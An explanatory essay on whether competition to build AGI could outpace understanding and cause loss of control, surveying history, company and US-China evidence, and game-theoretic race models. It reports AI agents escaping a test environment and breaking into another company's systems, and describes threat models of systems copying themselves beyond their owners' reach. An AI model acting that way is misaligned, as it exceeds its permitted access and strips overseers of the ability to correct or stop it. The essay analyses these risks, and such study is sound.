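# Could a Race to Artificial General Intelligence Outpace Understanding and End in Loss of Control?

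## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Several companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some researchers, and at times the companies too, have feared that competition will push developers to build AGI faster than they can understand it, and that people may be unable to control it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published a version of this worry in 1960. It reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months.

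### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out tasks nobody pays for and adds a requirement for autonomy. A system that could take over an accountant's job one day and a structural engineer's the next, with no loss of quality, would be a candidate under either definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

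Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover, where problems tend to appear. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. They could not have detected this fault from its training scores, because going to the coin and going to that place had scored the same.

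Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct important AI systems, and cannot easily regain that ability. In the active form, a system itself undermines oversight, for instance by copying itself onto servers its owner cannot reach. In the passive form, people lose control by relying too heavily on AI, even though the system does not resist them. For example, a finance ministry might leave its decisions to AI for so long that no official could take them back. People who worry about a race usually mean the active form, but competition could also cause the passive one, because checking every decision makes an organisation slower than rivals that don't.

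The last term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Suppose a model finds a cheaper way to train models. Its developer uses the method to train a more capable successor, which then finds an even better method. If this cycle ran quickly, the final stretch of a race might last months instead of years, leaving little time to notice a mistake.

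### Five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers compete. Companies and states try to build AGI, and each moves faster because it expects a rival to get there first.
2. Competition buys speed with safety. Three more months of testing mean a release three months later, so a developer that fears its rivals tests less than it otherwise would.
3. Capability therefore outruns understanding. New models arrive before researchers can explain the old ones or predict what the new ones will do.
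4. Developers deploy systems whose goals and effects nobody can vouch for, and give them access to code, money or infrastructure because a rival would.
5. People lose control before they can correct the error. With most technologies a failure is the occasion for a repair. Here the failure takes away the means of repair.

Each step of the argument can fail separately. Competition may be weaker than it looks if one developer is so far ahead that it can wait. Or competition may be fierce without harming safety. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, made that objection in *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group on a book about AI risk. Brundage argued that firms might invest in safety out of self-interest if customers reward them for it, and that AI built for long, close work with people might need to be safe to be useful. This objection has some merit, since people don't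 want an assistant that deletes the wrong files.

Understanding may also keep up, because stronger models give researchers better material to study. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. But it also says that safety progress needs to grow relative to capability progress.

Systems that nobody fully understands may still behave well, their owners may confine them to settings where mistakes do little harm, and some mistakes can be corrected. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI system that is able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether all three conditions will ever be met at once. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the capabilities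 will never develop or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Doubt about one step makes the conclusion less likely without refuting the other steps. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. If that person comes to think the trade of safety for speed is only half as likely, the total drops to about 16 per cent, though the case for the other four steps is unchanged. Evidence for one step can likewise raise the total only so far. Proof that a race exists will not persuade a reader whose doubt is about whether errors will be correctable. The overall probability of losing control of AI could be higher than this total, since a developer with no rivals might also build something it cannot direct.

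### From Wiener to the pause letter

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours, clearly outplayed its programmer. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but argued that this understanding comes too late to help if it takes longer than the machine's task.

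An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared the uninformed operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because they cannot sense where their limbs are. He imagined a military machine trained on war games, which might win on points with a policy that the country would not survive. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt need to be certain that the goal they gave it is what they want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

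Most of this concerns how fast a machine runs, not how fast people build it. Wiener discussed the pace of science only at the end, where he called it naive to assume that rushing to use new powers is always better, but he did not blame the rush on competition.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, contributed the idea of recursive self-improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. People now cite the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued there that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and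 those machines could design better ones again. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, and his argument also has a gap, because an explosion happens only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

Good's 1965 paper also urged haste. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a sentence that later writers almost always leave out, as James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. A remark in a private note is weak evidence,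 but it does connect rivalry with loss of control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) treated the connection at length in *Superintelligence*. He mainly asked how the makers of the first self-improving AI could set its starting conditions so that humanity survives the intelligence explosion. A later chapter, which *Superintelligence 28* summarises, deals with rivalry. If several projects are close to success and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom and two colleagues also developed this idea in a formal model. Collaboration would slow progress and let teams share what they learn about safety. Brundage doubted that this simple picture fits real AI competition, which mixes market rivalry with state-funded research, and valued it mainly as a prompt for richer models.

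OpenAI, itself an AGI developer, warned in its 2018 charter that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if any safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also asked what would follow if the field succeeded, and in *Human Compatible* (2019) he treated the problem as one of design. He criticised the standard way of building AI, in which people specify a fixed goal and the machine gets better at reaching it. If the goal omits something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. He gave competition a smaller part in the book, using it to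 explain why progress will not stop by itself, since human-level AI could be worth many trillions of dollars. Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, replied in the *New York Times* that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment, which would temper a machine's pursuit of its goals. If Mitchell is right, deploying an AGI in a hurry is much less dangerous than the argument implies.

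The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) combined these ideas into a demand. The open letter described laboratories caught in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that no one, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked all laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the letter argued that this point had come.

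In all, 31,810 people signed the letter. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) records that Bengio was one of them. He later chaired the International AI Safety Report. The number of signatures shows how widely people shared the fear, but it isn't evidence that a six-month pause would have been long enough, and the letter gives no reason for that length.

### Two neighbouring claims

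People often conflate the race argument with the claim that AI is dangerous however slowly it is built. The case of a single developer with no rivals and fifty years to work helps distinguish them. If that developer would probably still fail to align a superintelligence, the race matters mainly because it brings the failure closer. If the developer would probably succeed, the problem is lack of time, and slowing down is a real remedy. Russell's criticism of fixed goals applies however slowly the developer works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes race dynamics as an amplifier that makes misuse, misalignment and other risks more likely and more severe. On that reading, a person can consistently hold both claims.

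They do lead to different requests. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely, and strong public support. Waiting alone would not meet those conditions, because somebody would also have to do the research and win over the public.

The other claim is that the danger is the wrong country winning. People who believe this assume that AGI will do what its owner wants, and worry about who the owner will be. The race argument casts doubt on that assumption, because a winner that hurried might be unable to control its system, and it would then matter much less who owned it. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, reporting on a workshop about a race for transformative AI, list the two pitfalls separately: developers may neglect safety procedures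 to use the technology sooner, and most people may get no share of its benefits.

OpenAI's chief executive has lately put more emphasis on who holds power. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold that power widely. It does not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival, though Altman does expect periods when developers will have to work together on serious alignment problems before going further. Anyone who fears both the wrong winner and a loss of control has to decide which risk is larger, because the first is a reason to speed up and the second is a reason to slow down.

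## Is there a race to AGI, and who is in it?

Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. The evidence for the race between companies is much better, and either race could exist without the other.

To establish that there is a race to AGI, the evidence has to show that competitors are close enough for speed to matter and that fear of a rival changes what they do. Fast progress alone is not enough, because a company that expected AGI to earn trillions might spend just as heavily if it had no rivals.

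### The companies

The leading developers are close to each other. The best models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard version and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to two reviews by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026). Both companies gained about 70 points or more in eight months, and at that average pace Anthropic's nine-point lead equals roughly a month of progress. The order also depends on the setup, since Astra scored 100 per cent on a version adapted to OpenAI's models.

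The commercial ranking is also unsettled. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, mainly because Anthropic had pursued business customers early. But it said the lead could be fleeting because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

Anthropic has had to disclose its spending plans because it wants to sell shares to the public. Its filing of early November 2026 listed $895.4 billion in commitments, and an amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and about half of the total before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's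 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Four such quarters would total $68 billion, less than the coming year's obligations, so Anthropic has to keep growing or raising money.

That makes slowing down expensive for Anthropic, whatever its managers come to think about safety. They do have some room to slow down, since nearly a quarter of the commitments in the first filing were conditional or could be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The contracts don't show why Anthropic chose this pace, though. It could have signed the same ones simply because it expected customers to want that much computing.

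We can judge motives only by what people in the companies say. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) found that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI towards systems that may be impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

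Anthropic's history is further evidence of a race. Its founders left OpenAI because they were alarmed at how fast it was moving, and their company is now OpenAI's closest competitor.

There are reasons to discount such statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree. Still, competition does not rule out all restraint. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

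It is also unclear where this race would end. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and the head of the chip company Nvidia spoke openly of the arrival of AGI, yet nobody declared the contest over. Coxon described the goal as "self-improving superintelligence". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that the race metaphor fails because AI competition has no finish line. That is a fair criticism of the word, but the competitors are under no less pressure, because without a finish line they have no obvious point at which to stop.

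### The American case for a race with China

China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of falling behind China to that plan. Under President Biden, those fears became a strategy. Several officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. From October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips.

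In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by stating that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in ...". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

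Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the case its bluntest form. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September, while OpenAI's own staff were asking for restraint, he answered them: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, nothing else would matter. (By November Bessent was combining this with calls for the two countries to work together on reducing the risks.)

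Bessent's argument is stronger than it may seem, because it doesn't require China to be racing. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep moving at their present speed, a one-year American pause would put them six months ahead, even if nobody in Beijing cared about AGI. The American lead is also small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Those figures are old, and by late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones, but a lead of a few months leaves the United States little room to pause.

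### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke concluded in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI is among American companies, which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. China's leaders, they said, had not made AGI a national target and wanted AI above all to help the economy move away from cheap exports. They saw no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project-style effort.

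Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later book chapter. He wrote that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

One of his co-authors set out much of the evidence in Transformer. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also had not moved to concentrate computing power in one place, which a serious state project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they are pursuing AGI, but with far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

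The same article describes who in America told the story and what they wanted. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules. Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely believe the claim, and people with a financial interest in a claim can still be right. The Chinese documents and budgets are better evidence that they exaggerated than their motives are.

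American behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. A government that expected the first AGI to bring lasting dominance would not sell its rival the chips to build one. Yet the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in 2025, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes, and later allowed conditional sales of the more capable H200. Rendall and colleagues take this repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

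The administration had a different idea of winning. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", a goal that selling chips to China would serve. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. So in 2025 the two governments had more in common than their rhetoric suggested, since both mainly wanted their technology widely used and were competing for markets. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars avoid calling the whole competition an arms race for a similar reason. AI has many uses and is not a weapon system, though there could still be an arms race in its military applications.

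Ó hÉigeartaigh's case has two weaknesses. It relies heavily on public documents, and a government would not announce a secret programme in a five-year plan, though the chips and power stations for one would be harder to hide. More seriously, China's restraint may be partly due to a shortage of chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would not make sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason for the restraint, China might start racing once it has the chips, and each loosening of American export controls brings that closer.

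### China's moves in autumn 2026

Most of this evidence also predates the autumn of 2026, when the picture became less clear. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, although foreigners could still use them through websites and apps (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). Rendall and colleagues, writing that same month, had given the lack of secrecy and technology controls as a reason to doubt that a race was under way, and China is now drafting such controls. But they are mild, since they exempt technology that developers have already released openly, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. A government that thought it was close to a decisive advantage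 would probably keep more to itself.

In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had earlier described the party's approach to AI as "very instrumental". *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026) reports that he called the essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that only Americans are preoccupied with superintelligence. But it describes superintelligence as a danger, and a government that agrees has a reason to stay out of a race. That reason is not conclusive, since fear of AI also led Anthropic's founders to develop it themselves.

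The best evidence that Chinese companies are trying to keep up is the accusation that they are copying US models. In September three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said the US government saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

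Bessent's argument depends partly on who is right about this. A developer that depends on copying can follow the leader closely, but it can't pass the leader by copying, and it has nothing new to copy if the leader stops. If China depends on copying, it would also slow down in the example of the one-year pause, and might never take the lead. If the two people familiar with the developers are right, more of the progress is China's own and Bessent's worry is better founded. Either way, a country that copies the leader and restricts some of its exports looks more like a determined follower than one trying to reach superintelligence first.

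### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Even if China is not racing to build AGI, a rival's belief that it is could lead it to start. Suppose one country wrongly believes that another is racing, so it speeds up and tries to cut the other off from the equipment it would need. The second country's leaders now see a rival that is hurrying and treating them as an enemy. They conclude that AGI must be worth having, or at least that they can't let the rival have it alone, so they speed up too. The first country's belief is now true, and its officials feel vindicated even though they helped cause the race.

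Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to America. The following year US intelligence thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Americans called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election.

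The gap turned out to favour the United States. US satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Kennedy administration went ahead with a large buildup anyway. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines.

Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary throughout, explained the decision in a speech in San Francisco that September. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but enough industry to build many. Washington could not be sure what the Soviets intended, so it built first as insurance. McNamara conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and he thought the Soviet buildup then under way was partly a reaction to the American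 one. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

How much of that was a reaction is disputed. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974 that American forecasts had underestimated Soviet missile numbers for much of the 1960s, which does not fit the idea that exaggerated fears drove the whole contest. The two countries were also enemies before anyone spoke of a gap. The episode is therefore good evidence that a false belief can speed up and enlarge a race, but weaker evidence that it can start one.

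Some of the same steps are visible in AI. The United States has restricted chip sales and declared a race in an official plan. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. The draft export controls of October, which came five weeks after the distillation accusations, might be an early response of this kind, but the timing alone can't establish that.

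A mistaken belief about AI could also last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Satellites could check Khrushchev's boasts, which were bluffs, because missile launchers are large and stay in place. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are much harder to count. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture will not show whether its computers are training a superintelligence or running a shopping app.

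## Why would competitors accept risks that none of them wants?

OpenAI's chief scientist thinks that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, yet OpenAI remains in the race. One explanation is that such warnings are insincere. Another comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. It can explain why competitors would race even if they all mean what they say.

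The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers can each hurry or take care. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry, even though both would prefer that both took care. But the model assumes that hurrying is better without explaining why, and it doesn't show how much safety the developers give up or whether a third developer would make things worse. More detailed models are designed to answer these questions.

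### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

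The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. If μ is 10, it helps only a tenth as much as that increase in skill.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Few people at OpenAI would judge a safe AGI from Anthropic that harshly, so e = 1 is an extreme case even for bitter rivals.

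Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But if it would have won anyway, its system is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1. This set of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its choice alone.

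Under the formula, adding teams raises the risk. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and it wins less often with more rivals, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams but only lowers it to 60 per cent with five.

The most surprising result is that disaster becomes more likely when teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by Δ. Overtaking would give it an expected payoff of s − Δ, while staying behind gives it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams, so it gains by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore cuts its own safety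 to Δ/e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster, while a lead of a full point removes the risk. The leading developers are now only about a month apart, and this result is one reason to worry about that.

The formulas by Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all |
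|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise, and a team that knows its rival is close takes them to stay ahead. Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make it more likely that the winner is a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

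Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful, but it also depends on how the model is set up, as later models show.

### A fixed budget for speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, base their model of the race on scarce resources rather than skill. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

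They also identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from AGI. In larger markets, reaching AGI has negative expected value even for the firms, but they still race. Wioletta Dziuda explained the reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

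A much simpler contest can illustrate this. Each of n firms puts a share x of its effort into speed and 1 − x into safety. Its chance of winning is its x divided by the sum of all firms' x, and the winner's system fails with probability x. A safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If the system fails, every firm suffers a loss of D, including those that didn't win.

A firm's expected payoff is then its chance of winning safely, minus D times the chance that the winner's system fails, whoever wins. To find the equilibrium, we find one firm's best x given the others' choices, then require all firms to choose the same x. This gives x = (n − 1)/(n − 1 + n(1 + D)).

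If D is 0, a failure costs the winner its prize and nobody else anything. The risk is 33 per cent with two firms and 44 per cent with five. If D is 1, a failure costs every firm as much as a safe win would have earned, and the risk falls to 20 and 29 per cent. So the firms do respond to the danger. But look at what they can expect to earn when D is 1:

| Firms | Risk of failure | Expected payoff of each firm | Expected payoff of one firm that stays out |
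|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.27 |

The critical size here is three firms. With five, each expects to lose 0.14 and would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that withdraws expects to lose more, 0.27, because the other four still run a 27 per cent risk and it gives up its chance of the prize. So even a firm that believes the race is a mistake can be right to stay in it.

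A worse disaster does not end the race either. If D is 10, the five firms reduce the risk to 7 per cent. Each now expects to lose 0.49, but would expect to lose 0.64 if it stayed out. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan found a similar result in a model where two rivals decide when to deploy. Both bear the cost of a catastrophe whoever causes it, so that cost cancels out when a rival compares going first with going second.

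The firms could all gain by agreeing to slow down, but each would then profit from breaking the agreement. If each of the five put only 1 per cent of its effort into speed, failure would be very unlikely and each would expect to earn 0.19. If one of them then raised that to 10 per cent, it would win 71 per cent of the time and expect to earn 0.57, while the other four would be left with about nothing.

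In this example, consolidating from five firms to two lowers the risk from 29 to 20 per cent and turns an expected loss into an expected gain. But it also leaves AGI in fewer hands, which would not reassure people who mainly fear that a few companies will control it.

A binding commitment can help too. Suppose one of two firms commits to an x of 10 per cent instead of 20. Its rival now needs less speed to win, and its best reply is about 15 per cent. The overall risk drops from 20 to 13 per cent, and both firms do better than before, though the rival gains more (it expects 0.38, against 0.22 for the committed firm). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that commitment devices can help, and they told UChicago Harris that competitors should respond to a convincing one by slowing down. The commitment has to be convincing because, once the rival has slowed to 15 per cent, the committed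 firm would earn more by going back up to 18.

Limiting resources is less reliable. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Rationing computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

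### Do more rivals always make it worse?

One of those three economists had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that the danger is greatest with two rivals and that adding more reduces recklessness.

In that model, every player ends up with a working system, and looser restrictions make a system both stronger and riskier. Disaster occurs if the least restricted system crosses an unknown threshold. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up with equally loose restrictions. Their own safety limits how far they go, since a player that loosens restrictions more than the rest raises the danger for everyone, including itself. The incentive to go further is proportional to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of players.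 This expression falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five, because a slightly stronger system rarely changes who wins when there are many competitors.

Polborn uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate the problem. Some of the project's physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Later he was willing to go on if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. In Polborn's model, a player who shared Compton's first reaction would not affect the level of risk as long as one competitor was willing to gamble.

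The two results differ because they involve different kinds of disaster. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, a firm's caution matters only if it wins, so caution is worth less to each firm as more rivals reduce its chance of winning. If any firm's system can cause a disaster, a firm that takes an extra risk imposes it on everyone whether or not it wins, however many rivals it has. The first case fits a race that ends when one firm builds AGI. The second fits a world with many comparable systems, where one accident is enough to cause disaster, and is closer to how companies deploy AI today.

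Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model in which any laboratory can cause the catastrophe, and still finds that the danger rises with the number of laboratories. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and going slower gives safety research more time. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five.

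The 75 per cent is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If each extra laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. On balance, the models support the view that more rivals are worse, but not strongly enough for a regulator to safely assume it.

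Gan is also less hopeful about commitments by one firm. If one of three laboratories cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

### Does safety cost speed?

All these models assume that precautions slow a developer down or weaken its product. If they did neither, firms would take every precaution and there would be no dilemma.

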